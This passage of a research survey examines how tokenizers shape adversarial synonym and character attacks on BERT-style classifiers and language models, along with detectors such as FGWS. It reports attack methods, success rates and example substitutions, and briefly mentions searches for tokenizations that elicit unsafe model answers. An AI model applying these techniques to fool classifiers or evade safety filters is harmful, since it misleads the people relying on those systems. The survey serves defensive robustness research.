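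Later character-level attacks need very few edits, but they also fail to isolate the effect of splitting. The attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues flipped 64% of BERT's correct answers on SST-2, the two-class version of the same sentences, by changing a single character. Its most common edits inserted punctuation marks. A bracket in the middle of a word makes BERT's tokenizer split the word there, but it also adds a bracket to the text.

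### Twenty benchmarks with finer cuts

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the same-string test on three language models trained to follow instructions: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. All three use BPE and had seen only canonical tokenizations in training. The researchers tested them on 20 benchmarks, 11 multiple-choice and nine short-answer, on subjects such as school science, general knowledge and mathematics.

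In one condition, the researchers chose a cut at random from all those finer than the canonical one. This is a severe change. In the toy vocabulary with "revolution", the eight non-canonical cuts average seven tokens, and the canonical cut has one. In another condition, they split the entire text into single characters. The table shows the share of its usual score that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

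| Model | Random cut, all tasks | Single characters, all tasks | Random cut, multiple choice | Single characters, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 85.6% | 76.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 59.2% |

The models rank in the same order by their usual accuracy, so Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models cope better with words split in unfamiliar ways. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because there are only three models and they also differ in their training data and tokenizers.

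The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On an easy set of science questions, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 90.8% when the text was split into single characters, while OLMo's fell from 85.4% to 36.4%. By the measure in the table, OLMo kept 43% of its score, but guessing among four options would give about 25% accuracy. The measure can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

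Among the 20 benchmarks, BoolQ is one of the closest to two-class text classification. The model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it.

| BoolQ accuracy | Canonical | Random cut | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.8% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.2% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 71.0% | 67.0% | 61.8% |

More pieces did not always mean more errors. Qwen and Llama did slightly better on words split into single characters than on words cut at random, even though splitting into characters produces more pieces.

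To measure the effect of splitting words more finely in smaller steps, Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges. In the toy BPE vocabulary, six merges turn "newest" into a single token. If the tokenizer skips only the last merge, the word stays in two pieces, new + est·. If it skips e + s, it can't make the later merges that need `es`, and the word ends up in five pieces, new + e + s + t + ·.

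The setting p gives the probability of skipping a merge. If each of the six merges had a single chance and p were 0.1, "newest" would stay whole with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. At p = 0.5, the probability would be only 1.6%. Zheng and colleagues used nine settings from 0.1 to 0.9 and grouped the resulting texts by their length ratio:

length ratio = tokens in the new cut / tokens in the canonical cut

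For "newest", the ratio of pieces to words is 2 when the word is split into new + est· and 5 when the ending is split into single characters. Performance generally fell as this ratio rose. Averaged over the tasks, the trend was statistically significant (p = 0.003 on Kendall's τ, which tests whether two rankings agree). This is the most direct evidence that cutting the same words into more pieces makes a model less accurate.

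### Tasks where another cut helped

Splitting words into more pieces can also improve accuracy when the task depends on spelling. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks for Llama-3.1-8B and changed the tokenization without training the model further.

| Task | Canonical | Changed cut |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Find words whose initials spell an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
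| Choose the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The first three tasks used single characters. Counting the letter r in "strawberry" is easier when every r is a separate token. The gain on code is more surprising, because the model had to say what the code did rather than spell it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the characters may have given the model more direct access to the spelling of the code.

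The arithmetic result, the largest of the four, doesn't show the effect of cutting text more finely, because only the position of the cuts changed. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849 + 207 + 991 + 3. Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as 8 + 492 + 079 + 913, and accuracy nearly doubled. Both versions have four tokens, but in the second, each token has a fixed place value.

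### Pieces that the model has rarely seen

The choice of pieces may matter as well as their number. In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied tokens that BPE creates while building longer tokens and then rarely uses.

For example, five of the ten merges in the toy BPE corpus create tokens (`es`, `est`, `lo`, `ne` and `new`) that never appear when the finished tokenizer cuts the corpus, because later merges always absorb them. A model trained on that corpus would never receive `new` as an input. If someone then typed "newer", the tokenizer would return `new` + `e` + `r` + `·`, and the model would have to use a vector for `new` that training had never adjusted.

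To find such leftovers in real tokenizers, Sun, Yang and colleagues compared how often a token appears by itself with how often it disappears into longer ones:

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

F₁ is the number of times the token appears in the finished cut, and F₂ is the number of times a longer token built from it appears. In the toy corpus, `new` has a ratio of 0 / (0 + 6) = 0, and `low` has 2 / (2 + 5) = 0.29. Useful prefixes such as "re" can also have a low ratio, so the method checks the tokens on either side as well. Many different tokens can follow "re", but "includ" is nearly always followed by one of a few endings, such as "e" or "ing". A token counts as a leftover only if it has a low ratio and its neighbours are this predictable.

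By this definition, leftovers made up between 4% and 10% of the English tokens in six tokenizers, including those of the Qwen, Llama 3 and GPT families. They can appear when a tokenizer splits a word in an unusual place. For example, the typo "asssembly" becomes `ass` + `sembly`, and `sembly` is rare.

Sun, Yang and colleagues put one such disturbance into each of 10,000 questions. They scored the models' answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Qwen-3-8B's score fell by 1.78 points, and the larger Qwen-3-32B's fell by 0.98. When they removed the leftover tokens from the tokenizer without retraining the models, the losses shrank to 0.82 and 0.29 points.

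The change is a version of the same-string test, since each model received the same misspelled questions split in two different ways. Scores on these questions rose only slightly, from 79.66 to 80.16 for the smaller model and from 83.12 to 83.30 for the larger one. The losses also shrank because scores on the correctly spelled questions fell slightly.

The changed tokenizer avoided the leftovers even though it produced about 1.5% more tokens than the original on a sample of web text. It could split a word into more pieces and still give the model pieces it had learned better.

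Rarely trained tokens may therefore explain some of the harm that fragmentation does, but the evidence is indirect. Sun, Yang and colleagues inferred poor training from low frequency and did not measure how well the models had learned each token. They also tested misspellings, whereas synonyms from a thesaurus are spelled correctly. All six tokenizers use BPE or a variant of it. WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by merging, so BERT could have similar leftover tokens, but a rare synonym would introduce them only if its canonical tokenization contained them.

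### From question answering to synonym attacks

The language models in these tests were much larger than BERT. If weaker models do perform worse on unfamiliar cuts, BERT could lose more than Qwen or Llama did. A smaller Llama model that Steger and colleagues trained on a task about letters in words lost 29.8 points on random cuts, although that task is unusually sensitive to tokenization.

All three models that Zheng and colleagues tested did better on short answers than on multiple choice. The researchers suggest that a model writing an answer benefits from its own recent output, which is tokenized normally. A classifier gives its label without writing anything first, so the multiple-choice results are the better guide to how a classifier would behave.

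BERT classifiers lack instruction training, but this may matter less than it first appears. Zheng and colleagues found that models without it wrote nonsense, such as "haviin" for "having", when continuing a text split into single characters. But the Llama base model could repeat a word from an unusual cut 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the instruction-trained version. Both models performed close to chance at telling an unusual cut from a real misspelling. The base model apparently recognised the words but imitated what looked like bad spelling, which a classifier can't do because it doesn't continue the text.

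Sentiment classification may be less fragile than question answering. When Sun and colleagues put one typo into a random word of a question, the share of BERT's answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 80.4% to 35.6%. When they did the same to film-review sentences, BERT's score fell by only about seven points. The difference may arise because a review often contains several words that point to the same label, while a question may depend on one name or date.

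A synonym attack also splits far fewer words. Suppose a 100-word review has one token per word, and the attack replaces 13 words with substitutes of three tokens each. TextFooler changed about that share of words on Yelp. The review grows from 100 tokens to 126, or 1.26 times as many, whereas cutting English text into single characters usually multiplies the token count by four or more. However, TextFooler changes the words that most affect the classifier's prediction, so each extra token could do more harm than one added at random.

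The biggest obstacle to applying these results is probably that attackers can choose their substitutes. Tests with random cuts measure average damage, while an attacker tries many substitutes and keeps the most harmful. The average loss can be small even if a few cuts are very harmful. Zheng and colleagues mention work by Geh and colleagues, who searched for cuts that made language models produce unsafe answers. A synonym attacker can't choose how a given word is cut, but can choose among words that the tokenizer cuts differently.

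Even so, fragmentation seems unlikely to be the main reason these attacks succeed. Splitting the whole text at random lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 12% on average. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran TextFooler against an older Llama model prompted to classify SST-2 sentences, the attack flipped 86% of the model's correct answers. The two figures come from different models and tasks, and only TextFooler searched for the worst case, so the gap between them can't show how much of the attack's success is due to meaning or frequency.

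An experiment by Abad Rocamora and colleagues gives another indirect hint. They trained BERT on texts with harmful single-character changes, which reduced the success rate of such changes from 64.0% to 20.3% but left TextFooler's at 95.2%. If TextFooler worked mainly by giving BERT broken words, training on broken words should have lowered its success rate too. The evidence is limited because TextFooler already succeeded on nearly every text, which could hide a modest improvement, and because many of the character changes inserted punctuation instead of producing pieces like those of a rare synonym.

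Anyone with a copy of a BERT classifier could measure the effect more directly by taking each text whose label TextFooler flipped, restoring the original words, and splitting them into as many pieces as their substitutes had. If the label flipped again in most texts, splitting alone could account for much of the attack's success. If it flipped in only a few, the attack must depend mainly on the meaning or frequency of the new words, or on the particular pieces they contain.

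## Do classifiers with different tokenizers differ under attack?

Synonym attacks change fewer predictions from RoBERTa, which uses subword tokens, than from older networks that use whole-word tokens. The tokenizer could be part of the reason, but these models also differ in size, design and training.

### Whole-word networks and RoBERTa

Mozes and colleagues ran the same attacks on RoBERTa and on two whole-word models, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN). The table shows each model's accuracy before and after the attacks. The PWWS success rates are calculated from these accuracies. The IMDB rates are approximate because the attacks on that dataset used a sample of 2,000 reviews.

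| Texts and model | Before | Random synonyms | Genetic attack | PWWS | PWWS success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 93.4% | 87.3% | 47.7% | 41.0% | 56% |
| IMDB, CNN | 86.0% | 73.0% | 10.7% | 10.2% | 88% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 83.1% | 64.7% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 98% |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 94.9% | 87.2% | 40.8% | 57.4% | 40% |
| SST-2, CNN | 84.0% | 71.8% | 19.6% | 28.1% | 67% |
| SST-2, LSTM | 85.2% | 73.4% | 21.3% | 28.6% | 66% |

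RoBERTa does best against every attack, even when the synonyms are chosen at random. However, it was pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text, which contained many rare synonyms in context, before it was trained on reviews. The older networks had no comparable pretraining and are much smaller. The difference in pretraining, size or tokenizer could explain the result.

The CNN and the LSTM both read whole words, yet PWWS reduced the CNN's accuracy on IMDB to 10.2% and the LSTM's to 1.6%. Architecture can therefore affect accuracy under attack even when the tokenizer stays the same. The size of RoBERTa's lead may also depend on the attack. On IMDB, BERT was about 13 points ahead of an LSTM under TextFooler, while RoBERTa was 39 points ahead under PWWS.

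One weakness of whole-word models is that any synonym missing from their vocabulary becomes the unknown token. Mozes and colleagues tried replacing every out-of-vocabulary word with a random related word from the training vocabulary. Under the PWWS attack, this raised the CNN's accuracy from 10.2% to 27.4% on IMDB and from 28.1% to 47.4% on SST-2. The LSTM's accuracy rose from 1.6% to 17.3% on IMDB and from 28.6% to 49.7% on SST-2.

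The repair recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost on IMDB and just over a third on SST-2. A subword model can read these missing words in pieces, so its tokenizer probably protects it from some of the harm. On SST-2, the repaired networks came within ten points of RoBERTa. However, PWWS chose its substitutes without the repair in place, and an attacker who knew about the repair could have picked harmful words from the vocabulary instead.

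A fairer comparison would be to train ordinary BERT and one of the whole-word versions described in *Pretraining without Wordpieces* on the same text, and then attack both.

### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

To isolate the tokenizer's effect, *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 14 language models with different tokenizers but almost everything else the same. They all use the Llama-3.2-1B architecture, with about a billion parameters excluding token embeddings. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. If two vocabularies shared a token, both models started with the same vector for it.

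The tokenizers come from existing models, and each new model is named after its tokenizer. For example, TokSuite's ByT5 is a different model from Google's ByT5, but both read text as bytes, the units in which computers store it. An unaccented English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. ByT5 needs only 259 vocabulary entries because it reads bytes. The mBERT tokenizer uses WordPiece, XGLM uses Unigram, and most of the others use BPE.

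Steger and colleagues found that splitting words more finely than usual lowers a model's accuracy. This is partly because the model never saw such splits in training. The TokSuite comparison avoids this problem because each model was trained on its own tokenizer's splits. ByT5, for example, normally reads single bytes.

The English test starts from 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is", followed by four cities. Native speakers of each language wrote versions with misspellings, different wording and other changes. The model chooses the answer with the highest probability, adjusted for the answer's length in bytes. Altıntaş and colleagues measure the drop in accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original questions.

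A model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 76% has a relative drop of 20%. A negative drop means that the model did better on the altered questions. The calculation is the same as for attack success rate, but nobody searched for the most harmful changes. The results therefore show average damage, and they come from question answering rather than sentiment classification.

### Misspellings and similar words

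The table gives the drops for six kinds of change to the English questions. The BPE column shows the lowest and highest drops among nine models. It leaves out Gemma-2, which Altıntaş and colleagues list as Unigram even though its public implementation specifies BPE.

| Change | ByT5 (bytes) | mBERT (WordPiece) | XGLM (Unigram) | Nine BPE models | Mean of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 6% | 15% | 13% | 8–24% | 14% |
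| Typos | 17% | 11% | 11% | 8–24% | 15% |
| Wrong neighbouring key | 19% | 24% | 18% | 5–23% | 18% |
| Deleted characters | 9% | 14% | 13% | 9–21% | 13% |
| Historical spellings | 6% | 11% | 18% | 8–32% | 20% |
| Similar words | 8% | 2% | 8% | 5–9% | 7% |

Byte-level input should help with misspellings. If someone types "doctro" for "doctor", ByT5 receives the same six bytes with the last two swapped. The mBERT tokenizer, which has a token for "doctor", splits the misspelling into doc + tro, and GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into doct + ro, so neither model receives the token it learned for the correct word.

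ByT5 lost less than average on spelling errors, deleted characters and historical spellings such as "capitall". But it did slightly worse than average on wrong keys and on typos, the category that includes "doctro", so keeping most of the letters in place evidently didn't always protect it.

The advantage of bytes looks larger in Turkish, which builds long words by adding endings. Spelling errors caused a drop of 10% for ByT5, compared with 41% for mBERT, 32% for XGLM and an average of 22%. A subword tokenizer can split a Turkish word very differently after a small error. It can even handle the misspelling better than the correct form. For example, mBERT's tokenizer turned "ineğin" ("of the cow") into the unknown token but split the misspelling "inekin" into in + ekin.

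These comparisons rest on few examples. The English test has 1,180 questions covering 42 kinds of change, an average of 28 per kind, so a single answer can shift the measured drop in accuracy by three or four points. On English spelling errors, ByT5's drop was 6% against an average of 14%, a difference that may amount to about two questions. Altıntaş and colleagues report that all the differences they discuss exceed one standard deviation, which is a low bar, and that most of the differences they report passed a paired significance test.

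The "similar words" category is the closest to a synonym attack, and here ByT5's drop is almost the same as the average, 8% compared with 7%. This is as one would expect, since a byte model can't tell from spelling that "film" means the same as "movie" and has to learn it from context, just as a subword model does. The results in other languages are inconclusive. In Italian, ByT5's drop was 24% and the average was 22%, while in Turkish ByT5 did 8% better on the altered questions and the average drop was 13%.

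The similar words that native speakers substituted also did much less damage than PWWS, which flipped 56% of RoBERTa's correct answers on IMDB. The speakers picked words to keep the question's meaning, whereas PWWS picks the synonym that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct label. The tasks also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the damage comes from PWWS's search for the most effective synonyms.

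A change can cause errors without splitting a word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", six of the 14 models no longer answered correctly. Both spellings exist as single tokens, so the models received a familiar token with the wrong meaning.

Testing a byte-level classifier would be a good way to check whether fragmentation helps synonym attacks succeed. A subword model might keep "funny" as one token and split "risible" into four, but a byte model splits common and rare words alike, giving five tokens for "funny" and seven for "risible". If TextFooler fooled a byte-level classifier as often as a subword classifier with the same training, the extra splitting of rare synonyms could not explain much of the attack's success. The TokSuite tests include no such attack.

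### WordPiece, BPE and Unigram compared

Averaged over all the kinds of change and all five languages, the models' drops range from 17% to 27%. TokenMonster, whose tokenizer looks ahead before choosing a token, has the smallest drop. The other 13 models have drops between 22% and 27%. The drop is 22% for XGLM, which uses a Unigram tokenizer, and 24% for mBERT, which uses WordPiece. The nine models with BPE tokenizers are spread from 22% to 27%.

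Differences of this size can arise without changing the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues trained three copies of Llama-3.2 from different random starting values, and the average drops were 24%, 26% and 27%. The choice among WordPiece, BPE and Unigram therefore has no clear effect on the overall result. The suite also has only one WordPiece tokenizer, mBERT's, so any peculiarity of its vocabulary would look like a property of WordPiece.

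XGLM's low average drop comes largely from converting decorated characters, such as letters in circles, into plain ones before its tokenizer splits the text. This step is separate from Unigram, and a BPE or WordPiece tokenizer could use it too. XGLM's drop was only 11% on text with such characters, compared with an average of 53%. Without this category, its mean drop is about 23%, slightly worse than the 21% for all 14 models.

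TokenMonster had the lowest average drop in accuracy across the five languages, even though its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and comes from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this is because it tokenizes words more consistently. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, while TokenMonster uses the same one for both. However, the TokenMonster model answered only 76% of the original questions correctly, against an average of 84%.

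TokenMonster also splits 56% of English words into more than one token, compared with 10% for mBERT. If frequent splitting made a model fragile, TokenMonster should have done worse than mBERT. Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of tokens per word and performance on their benchmark. Splitting words more finely may harm a model that wasn't trained on such splits, but a model trained with a tokenizer that always splits finely doesn't seem to be more fragile.

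Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more than the size of the model. When they trained the Llama-3.2 version at 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters, the average drop changed little (26%, 26% and 22%). The conclusion is weaker for English noise, the category that includes typos and wrong keys, where size made at least as much difference as the tokenizer. The drop fell from 20% to 15% to 9% as the model grew, and it ranged from 10% to 19% across the 14 tokenizers at one size.

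### Vocabulary size

A larger vocabulary contains more rare words as single tokens, so it might offer some protection against rare synonyms. Altıntaş and colleagues grouped their models by vocabulary size to look for this effect.

| Vocabulary | Models | Drop, similar words | Drop, historical spellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 259 entries (bytes) | 1 | 8% | 6% |
| About 32,000 | 2 | 6% | 21% |
| 50,000 to 130,000 | 5 | 7% | 19% |
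| 150,000 to 256,000 | 6 | 7% | 23% |

When an attack substitutes similar words, performance drops by about the same amount whether the vocabulary has 259 entries or 256,000. With historical spellings, the byte model's drop differs clearly from the others', but the subword models do not improve steadily as vocabulary size increases. One reason may be that the extra entries in large vocabularies are often variants of common words. Gemma-2's tokenizer, for example, has separate tokens for "hello" and "Hello".

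Differences in vocabulary size also make the comparison less controlled. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* that every vocabulary entry adds parameters to the model's token tables. In the TokSuite models, this alone raises the total from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters. If a model with a large vocabulary did better, its extra parameters could be the reason.

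Lopardo and colleagues examined ordinary accuracy, without attacks or misspellings, in 159 models from TokSuite and two other collections in which only the tokenizer varies. Accuracy among the TokSuite models differed by 4.5 percentage points on average, but by as much as 46 points on a single benchmark. None of the 29 tokenizer measures they tested, including tokens per word, reliably predicted accuracy across languages, tasks and collections. The XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma-2 tokenizers all have about 256,000 vocabulary entries but were spread across the accuracy ranking.

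These results show that it is hard to predict a model's behaviour from a single property of its tokenizer, even when the models are otherwise nearly identical, but they don't measure robustness to attack.

### Newer byte models

All 14 models in TokSuite trained on the same number of tokens. A byte carries less text than a subword, so the byte model, ByT5, trained on only 100 gigabytes of text, while the others trained on between 216 and 477. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four subword models on equal amounts of text, and the models' average drop stayed at about 24%. ByT5 was not among the four, so it might still have done better with more text.

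Processing bytes also takes a lot of computation. ByT5 uses 4.4 tokens per English word, while the subword tokenizers use between 1.1 and 1.8. Newer designs, such as the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) and the 2025 Bolmo models, reduce the computation by grouping bytes into longer units inside the model. BLT learns where to divide the stream of bytes.

Altıntaş and colleagues ran their English test on these models and on the public version of Llama-3.2-1B, which reads subwords.

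| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Drop, spelling and grammar | Drop, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLT-1B | 97% | 6% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 97% | 4% | 8% |
| Bolmo-1B | 65% | 13% | 23% |
| Bolmo-7B | 90% | 14% | 11% |

BLT and Llama did about equally well, and both Bolmo models did worse. The models were trained on different data, so the effect of reading bytes can't be determined from the table. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that a learned grouping of bytes is a kind of tokenization and may have similar weaknesses.

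Another approach, by Phan and colleagues, calculates the probability of each next byte from a subword model's token probabilities, without retraining the model. Applied to the TokSuite version of Gemma-2, it lowered the average drop from 26% to 17%. Most of this gain came from decorated characters, scientific notation and languages other than English. For English noise, the drop stayed at 16%, and for English spelling and grammar it rose from 14% to 17%. However, accuracy on the original questions fell from 86% to 65%.

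### Chinese, where one word is often several tokens

In English, tokenizers mostly split rare words. Many Chinese BERT models often split common words too, because they treat each character as one token and even common words often have two characters. The mBERT tokenizer, which also separates Chinese characters, splits 55% of Chinese words in the TokSuite measurements, compared with 10% of English ones. Substituting a synonym from a Chinese dictionary therefore often replaces several tokens with several others, even if both words are common.

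In *Expanding Scope*, Liu, Cai and Qi (2023) adapted English substitution attacks to Chinese. Chinese text has no spaces between words, so they first used a program called Jieba to group the characters into words. Without this step, an attack could replace half of a two-character word and leave a meaningless combination. The attack replaces words in order of importance, which it estimates by swapping each word for the unknown token, as PWWS does.

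They tried four sources of substitutes:

- HowNet, from which they took the five words closest in meaning.
- XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual masked language model that can propose words of several characters.
- Characters with the same pronunciation, which Chinese writers often confuse when typing.
- Characters that look similar because they share a component.

The target was a Chinese BERT classifier that sorts online shopping reviews into positive and negative. The team ran each attack method on 500 reviews, both with and without a filter that required the new text to stay close in meaning to the original. Four volunteers then rated 30 of the filtered texts per method on a scale of 1 to 5 for how well the original label still fitted.

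| Substitutes | Success rate, no filter | Success rate, with filter | Label still fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet synonyms | 81.2% | 56.5% | 2.94 |
| Masked language model | 53.7% | 48.0% | 3.41 |
| Same pronunciation | 74.1% | 49.6% | 4.44 |
| Similar appearance | 43.2% | 31.0% | 3.75 |
| All four combined | 96.0% | 87.5% | 3.13 |

In one negative review, the HowNet attack replaced the two-character word for "disappointed" with a four-character idiom for utter despair. The classifier had rated the original negative with 83% probability but rated the new version positive with 56%. The substitute has twice as many tokens and is also a strange way to complain about packaging, so either difference could have caused the mistake.

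The unfiltered success rate of 81.2% is close to the 80.5% that Zang and colleagues reached on IMDB reviews when they attacked an English BERT using HowNet and a greedy search. The match is partly a coincidence, since the Chinese attack changed about a third of the words in each review and the texts are very different. Still, there is no evidence here that reading single characters protects a classifier from synonym substitution.

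Many of these synonyms were poor, as the volunteers' rating of 2.94 shows. Liu, Cai and Qi observe that the classifiers mostly withstood common synonyms, so successful attacks often relied on distant or unusual ones.

Replacing characters with others that have the same pronunciation is a better test of misspellings. In one review that begins "not good", the attack replaced the character for "not" (*bu*) with another *bu* that means "department". It also changed a character in the word for "pungent". The classifier's answer changed from negative with 99% probability to positive with 89%. A Chinese reader can often recover the intended word from its sound, which probably explains the high rating of 4.44.

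Each of these swaps exchanges one character for another, so the number of tokens stays the same. Without the filter, they succeeded on 74.1% of the reviews, so a misspelling can fool a classifier without splitting the text into more tokens. The English misspelling "doctro" keeps every letter of "doctor", whereas the replacement for *bu* keeps no part of the original character. Even using a byte model would not help there, because the two characters have none of their three bytes in common.

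Liu, Cai and Qi also attacked a RoBERTa classifier that sorts Chinese news into seven topics. Same-sounding characters worked better than synonyms on this task, succeeding 86.2% of the time against 74.9% for HowNet, and the four sources combined reached 98.2%. The filter made almost no difference. Replacing a character in the name of a country or region was especially effective, because some topics, such as the politics of Hong Kong and Macau, are tied to a place.

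Neither experiment compares tokenizers, since each task had only one classifier. XLM-RoBERTa has some tokens that span several Chinese characters, but the attack used it only to propose substitutes. Training two classifiers on the same text, one with such tokens and one with single-character tokens, would show whether the same dictionary synonyms fool one more often than the other.

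## How can substituted words be detected, and what does the tokenizer change?

A detector is a program that tries to recognise an attacked text so that someone can discard it or check it by hand. It receives only the altered text, not the original review, so it can't compare "impertinent" with "smart" and has to look for traces that a substitution leaves behind.

### Substitutes are rarer than the words they replace

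One such trace is the rarity of the substituted words. Mozes and colleagues counted how often each word occurs in the classifier's training texts and took the natural logarithm of the count. The table gives the mean log frequency of the words that three attacks on RoBERTa removed and of the words they inserted. The last two columns leave out substitutes that never occur in the training texts. The ratios are calculated from the means.

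| Attack | Replaced words | Substitutes | Ratio | Substitutes seen in training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 12 | 5.0 | 7 |
| IMDB, genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 16 | 4.0 | 12 |
| IMDB, random synonyms | 7.6 | 3.4 | 67 | 4.4 | 25 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7 | 4.0 | 2 |
| SST-2, genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 12 | 3.6 | 2 |
| SST-2, random synonyms | 5.4 | 2.1 | 27 | 4.0 | 4 |

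For PWWS on IMDB, the mean falls by 2.5 on a natural log scale, which is a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. A typical replaced word occurs about 990 times in the training reviews, and a typical substitute about 81 times. These figures are geometric means (the nth root of the product of n counts), so a few extremely common words can't dominate them.

The frequencies of replaced words and their substitutes still overlap a good deal. If both sets of log frequencies are normally distributed, a randomly chosen replaced word is more frequent than a randomly chosen substitute only about 75% of the time. A single rare word is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

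The gap is largest for the attack that picks synonyms at random, without using the classifier's scores. This suggests that most of the gap comes from the thesaurus, which lists rare synonyms beside common ones, while ordinary text repeats common words.

One baseline attack on RoBERTa replaces words at random positions with the most damaging synonym. Its substitutes were about as rare as randomly chosen ones, with means of 3.6 and 3.4 respectively on IMDB and 2.1 for both on SST-2. If RoBERTa were especially vulnerable to rare words, or to the pieces its tokenizer splits them into, the most damaging synonyms should have been rarer than average. These means show no sign of that, although averages can hide differences between individual substitutions.

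### How FGWS works

Mozes and colleagues' detector, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), uses the fact that the words attackers insert tend to be rarer than the ones they replace. It replaces rare words with more common ones and checks whether the classifier's confidence drops sharply.

1. Mark every word whose log frequency in the training texts is below a threshold δ.
2. For each marked word, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours among GloVe vectors (six for IMDB, eight for SST-2). Pick the one that is most frequent in the training texts.
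3. Put it in the text if it is more frequent than the marked word. Call the resulting text X′.
4. Let y be the label that the classifier gave to the text as received, X. Flag the text as attacked if p_y(X) − p_y(X′) is greater than a second threshold, γ.

To choose δ, the researchers attacked a separate set of texts with the random-position attack and compared the detector's results at different thresholds. They set γ so that the detector would flag at most 10% of the unaltered texts in that set.

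In the "smart sweet" review, FGWS replaces "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet", which happens to restore the original. The probability of "negative" falls from 56.3% to 0.1%, a drop of 56.2 points, so FGWS flags the review at any γ below 0.562.

FGWS can restore the original label without recovering the original word. In another review, the genetic attack changed "bothersome" to "galling". FGWS then changed "galling" to "annoying", which brought back the negative label.

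The comparison was with DISP, a 2019 detector that uses one BERT model to find altered tokens and another to predict the original ones. In the "smart sweet" review, DISP changed "a" to "the" and "impertinent" to "little" but left "odoriferous" unchanged. RoBERTa then classified the review as positive with 79.3% probability.

| Attack on RoBERTa | Detection rate, DISP | Detection rate, FGWS | F1, DISP | F1, FGWS |
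|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, PWWS | 66.2% | 76.4% | 75.4% | 82.3% |
| IMDB, genetic | 70.4% | 81.5% | 78.3% | 85.4% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 59.6% | 65.6% | 69.6% | 74.2% |
| SST-2, genetic | 57.2% | 57.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |

DISP and FGWS both wrongly flagged about 9% of unaltered IMDB reviews and between 11% and 12% of unaltered SST-2 sentences. DISP's task is harder because it also looks for altered characters, while FGWS handles only whole words.

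F1 here combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that really were attacked:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The test set for PWWS on IMDB had equal numbers of attacked and ordinary reviews. For every 100 of each, FGWS flagged about 76 attacked reviews and 9 ordinary ones, for a precision of 89% and an F1 of 82%.

A real service would probably receive far fewer attacks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reviews are attacks. FGWS still catches 76 of them, but it also flags about 920 ordinary reviews, and its precision drops to under 8%. A stricter γ reduces false alarms but also catches fewer attacks. Depending on the attack and on whether the false-positive rate was 1% or 5%, FGWS caught 33.6% to 90.0% of the attacked IMDB reviews and 31.7% to 67.2% of the attacked SST-2 sentences.

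### Why the detector has to count whole words

With a whole-word classifier, unknown tokens are a crude sign of an attack. Mozes and colleagues repaired inputs to such models by replacing out-of-vocabulary words with random related ones, and they also tested this method as a detector. Against PWWS on IMDB, its F1 was 45.4% for the convolutional network and 41.7% for the LSTM, compared with 83.9% and 77.4% for FGWS. Most of the useful evidence therefore came from words that were rare but not unknown.

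A subword classifier lacks even the crude warning. In the toy vocabulary, "risible" is split into four pieces, and a detector that counts token frequencies would find nothing unusual about them. To detect that "risible" is rare, it has to take the whole word from the untokenized text and look it up in a separate table of word counts.

FGWS counts how often a word occurs in the reviews used to train the classifier, but RoBERTa had already processed far more text before that training. It may therefore handle a word well even if the word never occurs in those reviews. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) instead uses a general frequency list of about 50,000 words and treats the roughly 5,500 with a count below 200 as rare.

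Their system, ADFAR, needs the list only after detection, when it chooses which words to replace in a suspicious text. It detects attacks with a second output on the classifier. The vector C, which represents the whole text, goes to a second table with one row for "attacked" and one for "normal". Bao and colleagues train the output on ordinary texts and on texts that an attack such as TextFooler has altered. This output can learn directly from subwords, without word counts, but it needs attacked examples, and a new kind of attack may not resemble them.

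### Fragmentation as a warning sign

Tokenizers mostly split rare words, so a detector could count subword pieces instead of looking up word frequencies. It would need only the tokenizer, but ordinary text also contains split words.

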